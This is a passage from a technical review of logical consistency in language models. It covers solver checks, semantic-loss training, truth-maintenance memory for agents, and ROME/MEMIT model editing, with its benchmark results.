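In the case-file method, published by Salla and colleagues in April 2026, a solver checks each new answer against the premises and the earlier answers. A case file is a set of premises, such as the rules for booking meeting rooms, with about five questions. Answering "entailed" commits the model to a statement, "contradicted" commits it to the statement's negation, and "unknown" commits it to nothing. In one example, a model affirms that two meetings can overlap and later that no room exceeds its capacity, although the premises imply that the overlap would put a room over capacity. The repair changes the first answer to "unknown".

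The main metric is the share of sets whose final commitments are consistent. A second is the average share of steps at which the commitments so far are consistent, which penalizes early contradictions. Revision cost is the number of commitments that would have to change to make the set consistent, and contradiction density is the share of steps at which a consistent set becomes inconsistent. The table gives results for DeepSeek-R1, in percent except for the last column.

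| Method | Accuracy per question | Consistent sets | Consistent steps | Revision cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | 80 | 56 | 70 | 1.9 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 84 | 60 | 73 | 1.7 |
| Majority of 20 attempts | 86 | 63 | 75 | 1.6 |
| Solver check only | 82 | 88 | 92 | 0.6 |
| Solver check and repair | 85 | 94 | 96 | 0.3 |

The full method took about 1.5 times as long as direct answers. Most of the gain in consistency came from the check, which replaces a conflicting answer with "unknown", yet "unknown" answers hardly became more common. In a second set of results for DeepSeek-R1, the check raised the share of consistent sets from 62% to 92%, while "unknown" answers rose only from 18% to 19%. Since 100 sets contain about 500 answers, repairing 30 of them should add at least 30 "unknown" answers, a rise of six points. These figures conflict, so it remains unclear how much of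 the improvement comes from abstaining.

The metric also does not penalize a model for answering "unknown" when the premises entail a statement. The model has missed a consequence, but the solver finds no contradiction because "unknown" does not commit the model to the statement being true or false.

The method also depends on the language model to translate answers into logic. Salla and colleagues judged 91% to 95% of its translations correct, depending on the type of case. At 93%, and if errors are independent, all five answers in a set would be translated correctly only about 70% of the time. Typical errors were extra variables and missing steps, and in one case the model confused a claim with its denial. Salla and colleagues report that every error in their sample led to the answer "unknown" rather than a false verdict of consistency.

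A translation into logic can lose information even when it has no obvious mistake. In *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) give the example of a rule that a person who reads a book gains knowledge, and the fact that Harry read *Walden*. A solver cannot conclude that Harry gained knowledge unless the translation also includes the facts that Harry is a person and *Walden* is a book.

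### How semantic loss works

LoCo-LMs ("logically consistent language models") use constraints in training, so they don't need a solver when they answer. Calanzone and colleagues train them with semantic loss, which Jingyi Xu and colleagues introduced in 2018. Training adjusts the model to reduce this loss, which is low when the model's probabilities make a logical rule likely to hold.

Let α be the rule and pⱼ the probability that the model answers yes to statement j. An assignment z labels every statement true or false, and z ⊨ α means that the assignment satisfies the rule. The loss is

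L(α, p) = −log Σ_{z ⊨ α} [ Π_{j true in z} pⱼ × Π_{j false in z} (1 − pⱼ) ]

The sum is the total probability of all the assignments that satisfy the rule.

Suppose the rule is "if a daffodil is a flower, it is mortal", and the model gives "a daffodil is a flower" probability 0.9 and "a daffodil is mortal" probability 0.2. Three truth assignments satisfy the rule: both statements are true (0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18), only the second is true (0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02), or neither is true (0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08). Their probabilities add up to 0.28, so the loss is −log 0.28, or about 1.27, using natural logarithms.

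Training can reduce this loss by raising the probability that a daffodil is mortal or by lowering the probability that a daffodil is a flower. The table compares the two, along with a corrected loss that also requires the premise to be true.

| P(flower) | P(mortal) | Probability that the rule holds | Loss | Loss if the premise must be true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.28 | 1.27 | 1.71 |
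| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 3.91 |

A model that denies that a daffodil is a flower gets a slightly lower loss than one that accepts that a daffodil is mortal. At the starting point, raising P(mortal) by 0.01 lowers the loss by about 0.032, and lowering P(flower) by 0.01 lowers it by nearly as much, about 0.029. This is the problem of choosing a culprit again. Semantic loss doesn't specify which belief to revise, so training makes whichever change is easiest.

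*Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* remedies this by adding known facts to the rule. If people have verified that a daffodil is a flower, the only acceptable assignment makes both statements true. The loss is then −log(0.9 × 0.2) = 1.71, and denying the premise raises it to 3.91.

The correction also removes most of the logic from the loss. Since −log(p₁p₂) = −log p₁ − log p₂, the corrected loss is identical to the ordinary loss for training a model to answer yes to both questions. The rule determines the answer to the second question before the loss is computed. One could get the same training signal by first deducing all the conclusions and then training on them in the usual way, which is close to what deductive closure training does.

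Richardson and colleagues give another explanation for why the bare rule is a weak guide. Three of the four possible assignments satisfy an implication, so a model that gave every statement probability 0.5 would satisfy it 75% of the time. They rescale scores so that chance is 0 and a perfect score is 1, which turns the 0.91 in the table into 0.64. If the premise must also be true, only one of the four assignments is acceptable, so the rule is much harder to satisfy by chance.

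The formula also treats the statements as independent. A rational person could have credence 0.5 that an unfamiliar object is a flower and 0.5 that it is mortal, and still be certain that if it is a flower, it is mortal. Semantic loss would multiply 0.5 by 0.5, give the forbidden combination (a flower that is not mortal) a probability of 0.25, and push the model to become more certain that the object is mortal or that it is not a flower. Calanzone and colleagues acknowledge that assuming independence can bias what the model learns.

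A rule that involves many statements has many possible truth assignments. Calanzone and colleagues avoid listing them by compiling each rule into a compact network of sums and products. On BeliefBank, compiling a rule and calculating the loss takes 2.5 milliseconds in total.

### What LoCo-LMs learned

In the first experiment, Calanzone and colleagues trained Macaw-Large on BeliefBank's rules and its facts about seven animals and plants, leaving out the facts that appear only as conclusions. They tested it on 12,636 facts about 85 others.

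| System | F1 | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Macaw-Large, no further training | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Trained on the same facts without the rules | 0.03 | 0.72 |
| ConCoRD | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| LoCo-LM | 0.96 | 0.99 |

Ordinary training on the facts failed because about 90% of them were false, so the model learned to answer no to almost everything. The LoCo-LM did better than ConCoRD, but it trained on checked facts and on rules from the same collection as the test rules, while ConCoRD had to estimate every relation with its NLI model. When Calanzone and colleagues trained on 75% of all the facts, including conclusions, ordinary training did as well as semantic loss, with a consistency of 0.98 for both. So the rules are useful mainly when few labeled facts are available.

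The transfer from seven subjects to 85 is real but fairly narrow, because the rules stayed the same and only the animals and plants were new. Calanzone and colleagues suggest that it worked because the new subjects resembled the old ones. In a second transfer test, they trained a Llama 2 model with seven billion parameters on properties of six broad classes, such as dogs and boats, and tested it on 432 subclasses. F1 rose from 0.21 to 0.72. Consistency on implications rose from 0.63 to 0.80, but consistency on reversed implications (if a thing lacks the property, it isn't in the class) fell from 0.84 to 0.59.

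Training on one kind of rule could also damage another kind of consistency. The table gives scores for the same Llama 2 model on BeliefBank after different kinds of training. The two consistency columns measure how well the model's answers agree with one another, and the scores are averages over four ways of wording the answers.

| Training | F1 | Implication | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
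| Negation rules | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.48 |
| Implication rules with known premises | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

The model trained on implications was almost perfectly consistent on them, but in 99% of cases it gave the same verdict on a statement and its negation. Its answers on EntailmentBank, a set of scientific statements linked by entailments, suggest why. It answered yes 2,557 times, never answered no, and gave 78 answers that were neither. A model that affirms everything cannot violate an implication, because violating one requires rejecting its conclusion. The model's 98% consistency on that test is therefore no evidence that it reasoned about the statements.

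The choice of answer words mattered just as much. The model trained on negation scored 99% on EntailmentBank when the permitted answers were "yes" and "no", but 3% to 5% when they were "true" and "false". It never output "no" with the first pair, and most of its outputs with "true" and "false" were neither word. The model trained on both kinds of rule scored about 68% at every depth of the reasoning trees, while the untrained model scored 87% on the shallowest trees and 63% on the deepest.

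Calanzone and colleagues conclude that the training did not harm fluency. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, rose moderately with the combined training, from 52 to 62. Ordinary training on the facts raised it to 117.

The results also depend on the rules being correct. Calanzone and colleagues warn that wrong or inconsistent rules can make a model less consistent, and that someone could deliberately use false rules to steer it toward the conclusions they want.

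### Decoding and training compared

The two methods are closely related mathematically. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares semantic loss with a layer that enforces a rule whenever a classifier makes a prediction. The layer gives forbidden combinations zero probability and divides the remaining probabilities by their sum. In the daffodil example, that sum is 0.28, and the semantic loss is its negative logarithm. Dividing by it gives "flower and mortal" a probability of 0.18/0.28 = 0.64, which makes it the most likely combination.

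The layer can never violate its rule, whereas semantic loss only makes violations less likely, so a trained model can still contradict itself on any given question. The looser constraint helps when the rule is wrong and excludes the correct answer, because the trained model is only biased against that answer, while the layer can never give it. ConCoRD is in between, since it applies its relations to every batch but lets a confident answer outweigh them.

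Calanzone and colleagues compared the running times of ConCoRD and a LoCo-LM on the BeliefBank questions. ConCoRD took 3,669 seconds. The LoCo-LM took 2,405 seconds to answer, plus 2,124 seconds of training beforehand, so its total time is lower once the questions are run at least twice. Almost none of ConCoRD's extra time goes to the solver, which takes less than 20 milliseconds per question. Most goes to the NLI model, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of statements. A batch of 100 questions with two candidates each has 39,600 ordered pairs of answers to different questions.

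ConCoRD can work on any subject that its NLI model can handle, but it only makes answers consistent within one batch. If a user asks about the sparrow's feet today and about birds tomorrow, the solver never compares the two answers. A LoCo-LM's training affects every conversation, but it only helps with rules that someone knew in advance and subjects similar to those in the training data.

ConCoRD is also easier to undo. An engineer who finds a bad relation can delete it and run the solver again. Calanzone and colleagues trained the Llama models by adding a small set of new weights beside the original ones. Removing the new weights restores the old model, but it removes every rule at once. The weights don't record which rule changed which answer, so withdrawing a single rule means retraining without it, whereas a TMS would follow the stored justifications.

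Like BeliefBank's solver, ConCoRD leaves the answering model unchanged, so the model will still answer "Tbilisi" the next time someone asks about Afghanistan alone. Training with semantic loss changes the model itself, so it gives the new answers without a solver. But short answers about single statements can't show that a LoCo-LM relies on its new answers in other tasks, as the fuller definition of belief requires. Swapping "yes" and "no" for "true" and "false" could move a score from 99% to 3%, so some of the training probably taught the models how to use the answer words rather than anything about birds or flowers.

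## How Tether and PACMI track reasons in an agent's memory

An AI agent's memory can record the reasons behind each belief, which the weights of a LoCo-LM cannot do. An agent is a language model that works through tasks in many steps using tools, and many agents keep notes between sessions. The notes are ordinary text in a database outside the model, and a program copies a few relevant ones into the prompt for each new request.

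This kind of memory has most of what a TMS needs. Each note is an explicit sentence, usually with a date, and a program can relabel or delete it without disturbing the others. Choudhary (2026), in *Keep Your Receipts*, contrasts facts in such a store, which anyone can inspect, with facts in a model's weights. BeliefBank also kept explicit beliefs outside the model, but *MemShift* (2026) points out that its constraints relate beliefs to one another and not to the versions of the sources behind them. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Memory in Language Agents*, take truth maintenance as a model for linking an agent's stored results to their justifications. Most agents store conclusions without the reasons for them.

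### A library and a revoked key

*Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how an assistant can act on an outdated memory. A user asks the assistant to verify three pieces of software. The library grouse v2 uses the model aspen v3, which is signed with the key onyx v4. All three pass, and the assistant stores the results. Twenty-two sessions later, the user mentions a security advisory that onyx v4 is no longer valid. Six sessions after that, the user asks the assistant to publish grouse v2. The memory still contains the sentence "Library grouse v2 passed verification", so the assistant publishes the library without checking it again.

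Every record was true when the assistant wrote it. The library now fails because of the rule for passing:

pass(v) = own(v) ∧ pass(u₁) ∧ … ∧ pass(uₙ)

Here own(v) means that nothing is wrong with version v itself, and u₁ to uₙ are the versions it depends on. Once own(onyx v4) is false, aspen v3 and grouse v2 both fail. But the advisory is about a key and the stored verdict is about a library, so a program that looks for newer information about the library finds nothing.

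Wang and colleagues observe that an agent can see its reasons for a verdict when it reaches the verdict, but no longer can by the time one of them fails. Their system, Tether, therefore records the reasons when the agent reaches the verdict. It stores one fact per record. A record of a verdict names an exact version and has the value true, false or null, where null means "not established". Tether adds a derived_from field, which lists the versions that the verdict rests on.

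After each session, a language model reads the transcript and about ten older records retrieved by a search, then updates the memory. When it records that grouse v2 passed, the list of components is in the same transcript, so it can enter aspen v3 under derived_from. It enters onyx v4 under the verdict on aspen v3 in the same way. When the advisory arrives, the model only has to change the verdict on onyx v4 to false, which it can do without seeing any mention of grouse.

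When the agent reads its memory, a program treats a version as bad if its own verdict is false or null, or if the store contains a mention of a higher version of the same object. The program then follows the derived_from links through the whole store and shows the agent null in place of any passing verdict that leads to a bad version. The search takes about 0.07 milliseconds and doesn't use a language model. The agent never sees the links, but it sees that nobody has established whether grouse v2 passes, so it runs the check and holds the library back.

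Tether repeats this search at every read without changing the stored verdicts. A TMS would change the labels. Wang and colleagues also tried that, but it made the agent less safe because the model that updated the memory later treated the changed labels as if a session had reported them, and left more failed objects marked as passing.

### Why the retrieved records are not enough

Wang and colleagues argue that without links, even a more capable model often can't spot the stale verdict. Suppose two memories are identical except that only one contains the revocation of onyx v4. A request to publish grouse v2 retrieves the same records from both, and none of them mentions onyx. The agent therefore has the same prompt in both cases and must make the same decision, or choose with the same probabilities. But it should publish only if onyx v4 hasn't been revoked. It can avoid a mistake in both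 cases only by running the check again, which the memory was supposed to make unnecessary.

The argument holds for a model of any ability, but only when the search retrieves nothing about the failed object. In the tests, an agent with a plain memory of facts decided whether to publish 657 failing objects in this situation without checking them, and published 645. When a record about the failure was in view, it published 199 of 318 failing objects. A model that reasoned better might have caught those 199. Showing the agent its whole memory helped, but even when the agent and the model that updated the memory could both see every record, the agent published 25% of the objects with a failure somewhere beneath them.

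### What FALLOUT measured

These figures come from FALLOUT, a benchmark that Wang and colleagues built to test Tether. Its main version has 60 simulated histories about software, research and manufacturing, with 720 requests covering 2,903 objects. Each failure occurs at least five sessions after the verifications it undermines. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna wrote the memories and acted as the agent, with instructions to reuse anything already established in its memory.

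Mem0, A-Mem and Graphiti are existing memory systems. Mem0 extracts separate facts and updates them, A-Mem links related notes, and Graphiti builds a graph of facts that records when each one was true. The middle columns give the percentage of failing objects that the agent published. The first is for objects that had themselves failed, and the second is for objects that depended on something that had failed.

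| Memory | Object itself failed | Failure upstream | Checks per object |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (verify everything) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.00 |
| Plain facts | 1.2 | 61.9 | 0.27 |
| Mem0 | 16.7 | 42.2 | 0.50 |
| A-Mem | 0.8 | 8.9 | 0.86 |
| Graphiti | 6.7 | 8.7 | 0.83 |
| Tether | 2.2 | 0.3 | 0.63 |

With plain facts, the agent published 55% of failing objects one step from the failure and 71% of those three or more steps away. With Tether, it published less than 1% at every distance beyond the failed object itself, and it used 37% fewer checks than verifying everything would have required.

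A-Mem and Graphiti look fairly safe, but mostly because the agent rechecked more than 80% of the objects rather than relying on either system. Graphiti stores facts as relations between two things, but a revocation often involves only one, so 56 of 240 revocations produced no fact about the revoked object.

A much simpler policy, which withdrew every stored verdict whenever anything failed, was just as safe as Tether but needed 32% more checks. Tether's links save work by letting the agent keep trusting verdicts unrelated to the failure. They could save more, since Tether also withdrew 9.6% of the verdicts that still held, in every case because a newer version of something the verdict depended on appeared in the store.

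Wang and colleagues also replayed 24 real security advisories for libraries in the programming language Go. When the user forwarded an advisory and asked for a recheck, the agent published 62% of the affected dependents with plain facts and none with Tether. When the user only mentioned the advisory in passing, the model usually failed to record which versions the advisory affected. With Tether, the agent still published none of the affected dependents, because of Tether's cautious rule about newer versions. Without that rule, it published 54% of them, because the links had no recorded failure to lead to.

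### When the reasons arrive separately

In the main test, the user states each dependency in the message that requests the verification. In conversation, the two usually don't arrive together. In a variant of FALLOUT, some dependencies came up one verification session before the verdict or two sessions after it. With Tether, the share of failing dependents that the agent published rose from 0.6% to 9.4% when the dependency came before the verdict, and to 22.1% when it came after.

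The search through the links still worked. Where the chain of links was complete, the agent published one failing object out of 370, and where a link was missing, it published 40 out of 81. If the dependency came first, the model recorded all 274 links whose facts were among the older records it was shown, and none of the 52 whose facts were not. If the dependency came last, the model had to amend a stored verdict, and often didn't, even with the verdict in view. Recording the links therefore had the same locality problem that Tether was designed to avoid. When Wang and colleagues supplied the true links, the overall rate of publishing failing objects in this variant fell from 9.1% to 0.2%.

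A weaker model also records fewer of the reasons. With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B in the main test, Tether published 30% of the failing dependents, compared with 78% for plain facts. About half of those errors involved a missing link, and the rest involved a failure that the model never recorded.

Agent memory differs most from the classical setting in how it obtains justifications. Doyle's problem solver gave the TMS a justification with every inference, and propagating a failure through recorded justifications has been a solved problem since the 1970s. A conversation contains no such record, so the memory system has to infer that one sentence was a reason for another, often when neither mentions the other.

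### PACMI and the value of given dependencies

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe PACMI as a truth maintenance system for memories in natural language. They take the dependencies between memories as given and ask what an agent gains from knowing them.

Suppose an agent remembers that a hotel has rooms on January 10, and has used a claim based on that memory in a decision. It then learns that the hotel is sold out. PACMI uses a language model to judge which memories the new information directly replaces, and marks the one about the rooms "superseded". It then follows the links from that memory, marking the claim "needs verification" and the decision "historical only". A memory that sounds similar but doesn't depend on the superseded one stays "active".

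These four states replace Doyle's IN and OUT for two reasons. First, the agent has to rank memories for retrieval, and a graded label can raise or lower a memory's rank. Second, a withdrawn memory is still the right answer to some questions, such as what the agent believed last week. PACMI answered all such historical questions correctly, while a rival method that rewrote old memories in place answered 42% correctly.

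The benchmark has 100 cases with three questions each. PACMI made 3 errors in 300 answers, and the best competing system, modeled on A-Mem, made 29. Most of this gain came from a separate step that checks whether a question assumes something outdated. On the 100 questions that do, PACMI made 3 errors with the step and 50 without it.

Propagation contributed much less. Without it, PACMI made 11 errors overall instead of 3, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.0574). The test could easily have missed a benefit from propagation, because each case has only six old memories and one piece of news, and the program retrieves five entries. The agent therefore usually saw both the news and the affected memories, whatever their labels. PACMI's perfect score at labeling the affected memories also means little, because the correct labels follow automatically from the links it received.

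### Conflicts that nobody states

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents notice a conflict that nobody points out. Its benchmark has 400 scenarios about everyday life, each with three questions. In half of the scenarios, a new remark changes the same fact as an old one. For example, a user who lived in Seattle sets up utilities for an apartment in Portland. In the other half, the change has to propagate to a different fact. For example, a user who cycles to work every day breaks a leg, and the assistant should stop suggesting bike routes although nobody has mentioned commuting.

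The best model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro from early 2026, got 55.2% right. When asked directly whether a fact of the first kind still held, it was right 92% of the time. When the question assumed the old fact was still true, the model objected only 30% of the time, and only 14% of the time for propagated changes. Some of the propagated cases are debatable. In one, a user who had settled in Portland finds a bark scorpion in a boot during dry heat. The assistant is supposed to conclude that the user has moved, but a holiday would explain the scorpion equally well.

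Retrieving the new information often didn't help. Chao and colleagues found that when a question assumed the outdated fact, LightMem, one of the better existing memory systems, failed in 99% of the cases where it had retrieved the newer evidence. It had kept both versions without choosing between them. Their own prototype, CUPMem, chooses as soon as new information arrives, and searches for old memories in areas of life that the change might affect. It raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 8.7% to 68.0%.

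*TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for such dependencies when an agent rejoins a team that has continued working without it. It first removes any stored item that the team has explicitly revoked or replaced. A language model then scans what happened during the absence and proposes events that might undermine one of the remaining items, deliberately proposing too many. A second step examines each pair of event and item and decides whether the event invalidates the item for the task at hand. For instance, if the team has changed its destination, a saved train recommendation has to be dropped, even though no message mentions trains.

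On STALE's propagated conflicts, TRACE scored 52% with a Qwen model, 89% with Gemini 3 Flash and 54% with DeepSeek V4 Flash. The best competing methods in the main comparison scored 30%, 70% and 27% respectively. Without the search for implicit conflicts, TRACE's score with Qwen fell to 26.5%. On another benchmark, where updates openly replace old facts, TRACE had no consistent advantage. On a subset of the propagated conflicts, CUPMem scored 81% to TRACE's 59%, but used four times as many tokens. TRACE's score on the same subset dropped from 73% for the shortest absences to 43% for the longest.

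Comparing each memory directly with new information is unlikely to catch those it invalidates through a long chain of other memories. *ConvMemory v3* (2026) reports a test on invented chains of two to four memories. Judging each memory on its own identified 6–11% of the invalid ones, while following links in a learned graph identified 68–80%.

### Testing a suspected dependency

StateGraph infers the links and keeps them. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a parcel addressed to 12 Elm Street. The courier label uses that address, a Thursday delivery estimate uses the route on the label, and an email announcing the Thursday delivery is waiting to be sent. A separate record mentions a handwritten gift note. The customer then changes the address to 88 Oak Avenue.

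StateGraph collects pairs of memories that might be related, using cues such as a shared task or the word "because". For each pair, it prompts a language model to judge whether the second memory would still hold if the first were no longer valid and everything else stayed the same. The link is strict if the second would fail, and weak if the first only contributes to it. If the second is unaffected, there is no link. This test separates dependence from similarity. For example, the gift note is about the same parcel, but it isn't linked to the address because it would still hold if the address changed.

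When the address changes, StateGraph follows the strict links to the label, the estimate and the email. Before withdrawing each one, StateGraph checks whether other current evidence supports it. If the courier had separately promised Thursday delivery to Oak Avenue, StateGraph would keep the estimate. Memories connected by weak links become uncertain instead of being withdrawn.

In a test with 50 cases, StateGraph withdrew 5% of the memories it should have kept. This rose to 19% without the counterfactual question and 21% without the search for other support. StateGraph's F1 score for identifying which memories to withdraw was 79.5, compared with 64.3 for a version of CUPMem.

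Recovering the links was much harder than using them. The first step found only 62.5% of the true dependencies, though some of the missed links made no difference because they led to memories that should have stayed anyway. Human annotators also agreed only moderately on the type of dependency, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.56 on a subset of cases that two people labeled (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The evidence is thin, because Wang and colleagues wrote the cases themselves, ran no significance tests and kept no record of how many times they ran each system. Since the same language model proposes the links, tests them and looks for other support, it can make the same mistake at every stage.

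### Asking the model for its reasons

Another approach is to make the model state its reasons when it reaches a conclusion. Choudhary calls these statements receipts, and measured how reliable they are. Claude Sonnet read 300 medical abstracts, 61 of them from retracted papers, and built a graph of facts, including summaries and judgments that two names refer to the same thing. For each of these, it had to list each set of source statements that would have been enough on its own to support it. When a paper is retracted, an item is kept if at least one of its sets contains no statements from retracted papers.

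To check a receipt, Choudhary deleted the evidence and asked the model five times whether it would still reach the same conclusion from what was left. Receipts for judgments about names were right 68% of the time after the real retractions and 85% after every statement of a certain type was deleted. Receipts for summaries were right only 33% and 36% of the time, respectively. In every error, the program kept a summary it should have removed, because the model had listed the evidence for each sentence but the program treated each set as enough to support the whole summary. Giving every sentence its own receipt raised accuracy to 100% and 88%.

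The reasons are hard to reconstruct later. Choudhary built the graph twice from the same abstracts, and the two versions differed in 29,475 items. Leaving out the retracted papers changed only 6,248 items, so comparing graphs with and without a source shows little about what depended on it. *MemShift* describes a log of everything the agent read as only an approximation of the true dependencies.

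### How the designs compare with Doyle's

| System | Node | Justification | Where the links come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tether | A verdict on one version | One list, all of which must hold | A model copies stated relations |
| PACMI | A memory | "Supports" and "used by" links | The test data |
| TRACE | An item of shared work | Explicit links, plus conflicts found on return | Records and a model's inferences |
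| StateGraph | A memory or planned action | Strict and weak links | A model infers and tests them |
| Choudhary's graph | A fact, link or summary | Up to eight alternative sets | The model reports them |

Tether's null corresponds closely to Doyle's OUT, since it withdraws a verdict without asserting the opposite. Tether's rule about newer versions works like an out-list, because a verdict stands as long as no higher version of anything it depends on is on record. But each verdict has only one justification, so Tether cannot represent a library that would pass for either of two independent reasons. PACMI doesn't check for a second justification either, and its test cases never require one. StateGraph does check for one, and it also rejects circular support, as Doyle's system did. Choudhary's receipts, with their alternative sets, resemble the labels in de Kleer's truth maintenance system.

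These systems all start from a known failure and trace its consequences. None of them does dependency-directed backtracking, which starts from a contradiction and traces back to the assumption responsible. They generally take the newest information as correct, much as AGM's Success postulate requires. A false alarm does little harm in Tether, because the agent can run the check again and find that the library passes, but an assistant that wrongly concludes that its user has moved house has no such check.

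### What stays the same in the model

All of these methods, like BeliefBank, leave the model's weights unchanged. Tether makes the agent's records consistent with one another, and its actions consistent with those records. Withdrawing a stale record makes the agent more accurate but not more honest, because an agent that relies on the record and says that grouse v2 passed is sincerely reporting what it takes to be true.

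Withdrawing a record also doesn't remove what the model learned in training, and Choudhary warns that a model can use that knowledge to fill the gap left by deleted evidence. The conclusion would then pass the check on receipts as justified, although no remaining source supports it. PACMI can identify an outdated assumption and still answer wrongly, as it did in all three of its remaining errors.

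Abouzahra (2026), in *Learning When to Withdraw*, trained the model itself to handle failed reasons. The prompts described planned actions, such as purchase orders, listed all their dependencies, and then announced that some condition no longer held. Three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters withdrew at most 6% of the actions they should have. After further training, versions of the smallest model withdrew 46% to 86%. But one of these versions also withdrew 26 of 34 actions that still had another valid reason. Versions whose training included such cases made this mistake at most once. Each version came from a single training run, so the exact figures may not replicate, but the pattern suggests that the version without such cases had learned to withdraw any action whose failed support appeared in the prompt, without checking whether other support remained.

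## What happens to related beliefs when one fact is edited

Model editing changes a model's weights, rather than an agent's memory, so that the model gives a new answer about one chosen fact. It is usually used to replace an outdated fact or correct a wrong one without retraining. If the model believed the original fact in the fuller sense, other answers depended on it and should change too. For example, a model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris instead of Seattle should also change its answers about the tower's country and time zone. An edit's ripple effects are the changes it causes, or should cause, in the model's answers about related facts.

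### How ROME and MEMIT change a fact

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), a locate-and-edit method, finds the part of the network that seems to recall a fact and changes the weights there. To find that part, Meng, Bau and colleagues (*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, 2022) ran the 1.5-billion-parameter model GPT-2 XL on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". They ran it again with noise added to the subject's name, which made "Seattle" less likely. They then repeated the noisy run many times, each time restoring one internal state to its original value, and measured how much of the lost probability came back.

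Across 1,000 statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state in a middle layer, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered up to 8.7 points. Most of this effect came from the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, rather than from attention, which carries information between tokens. Meng and colleagues concluded that these layers take in a representation of the subject and output stored facts about it.

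ROME therefore treats a weight matrix W in one such layer as a lookup table. A vector k, the key, represents the subject, and Wk, the value, represents its properties. For the Space Needle, ROME computes a key k₀ and searches for a value v₀ that makes the model answer "Paris" but still describe the tower as the same kind of thing. It then replaces W with

Ŵ = W + (v₀ − Wk₀)(C⁻¹k₀)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k₀)ᵀk₀)

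where C summarizes the keys that occur in ordinary text. Multiplying out gives Ŵk₀ = v₀, so the layer now returns exactly the new value. Of all the matrices that do this, Ŵ disturbs the other stored associations least. This is a kind of minimal change, but what it minimizes is the error in a layer's output vectors, not the loss of beliefs.

The difference becomes clear from the formula's effect on other subjects. For a subject with key k, the layer's output shifts by

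(v₀ − Wk₀) × (k₀ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k₀ᵀC⁻¹k₀)

The fraction measures how similar the two keys are. It is 1 for the Space Needle itself. If it is 0.3 for another tower, that tower gets 30% of the shift toward Paris. The formula has no term for logical relations. The sentence "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" has a different subject and therefore a different key, and Meng and colleagues acknowledge that changing it takes a second edit.

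*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, a method that inserts thousands of facts at once. MEMIT spreads the change over several layers (the third to the eighth in the six-billion-parameter GPT-J) and balances the errors on old and new associations instead of forcing the new ones to be exact. Its only consistency requirement is that the edits in a batch not give the same subject and relation two different objects, so a batch could place Rome in France and the Colosseum in Spain.

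A successful edit is weak evidence that the fact was stored at the edited layer. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found differences between where causal tests locate facts and where edits work.

### What counts as a successful edit

Researchers usually score an edit in three ways. Efficacy is whether the model prefers the new answer to the old one on the edited prompt. Generalization is whether it still does so when the prompt is reworded. Specificity is whether it still gives the right answers about similar subjects, such as other buildings in Seattle. The table gives these scores, as percentages, for GPT-J on CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false facts that Meng, Bau and colleagues compiled to test edits.

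| Method | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| Ordinary finetuning, one edit | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
| ROME, one edit | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |
| ROME, 10,000 edits | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 |
| MEMIT, 10,000 edits | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |

Finetuning on one false fact changed the answers about most related subjects, while ROME left most of those answers unchanged. One edit changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine. After ROME made this edit, GPT-2 XL wrote that Curie had invented the first vaccine, but it still wrongly described the physicist Robert Millikan as an astronomer, as it had before the edit. After the same edit with two other methods, it described Millikan as a medical scientist.

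Damage to other facts is also sometimes called a ripple effect. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing*, use the term only in this sense. They found that edits mainly disturb facts with similar internal representations, as ROME's formula would suggest, and that even the best existing method severely affected 16.51% of unrelated facts. The damage also accumulates over successive edits. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that specificity fell continuously and that the model forgot earlier edits, with ROME losing almost three times as many as MEMIT.

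### RippleEdits and MQuAKE

None of the three scores covers what follows from the new fact. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built a benchmark of 5,000 edits, RippleEdits, to test this. One edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. Four kinds of question check that the change spreads:

- Logical generalization: Prince should now be Carminowe's sibling.
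- Composition with facts about the new object: Carminowe's profession should be among the professions of Prince's siblings.
- Composition with facts about another subject: Carminowe should be a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince.
- Aliases: Carminowe should be a sibling of Prince Roger Nelson.

Two more kinds of test check that the edit does not change facts it should leave alone. Tyka Nelson should still be Prince's sibling, and Prince's mother should stay the same. In AGM terms, the first three kinds check closure, the alias tests resemble Extensionality, and the last two check minimal change.

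Cohen and colleagues tried three editing methods on five models. The methods changed the chosen fact but did poorly on most of the six criteria. Larger models handled the consequences of an edit better. Edits to well-known subjects caused more logical errors. Stating the new fact in the prompt, which changes no weights, scored best.

RippleEdits scores need careful interpretation because they count only edits that passed a first check. A method that fails on most edits is scored only on the few that worked. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that between 18 and 99 of 100 edits passed, depending on the condition.

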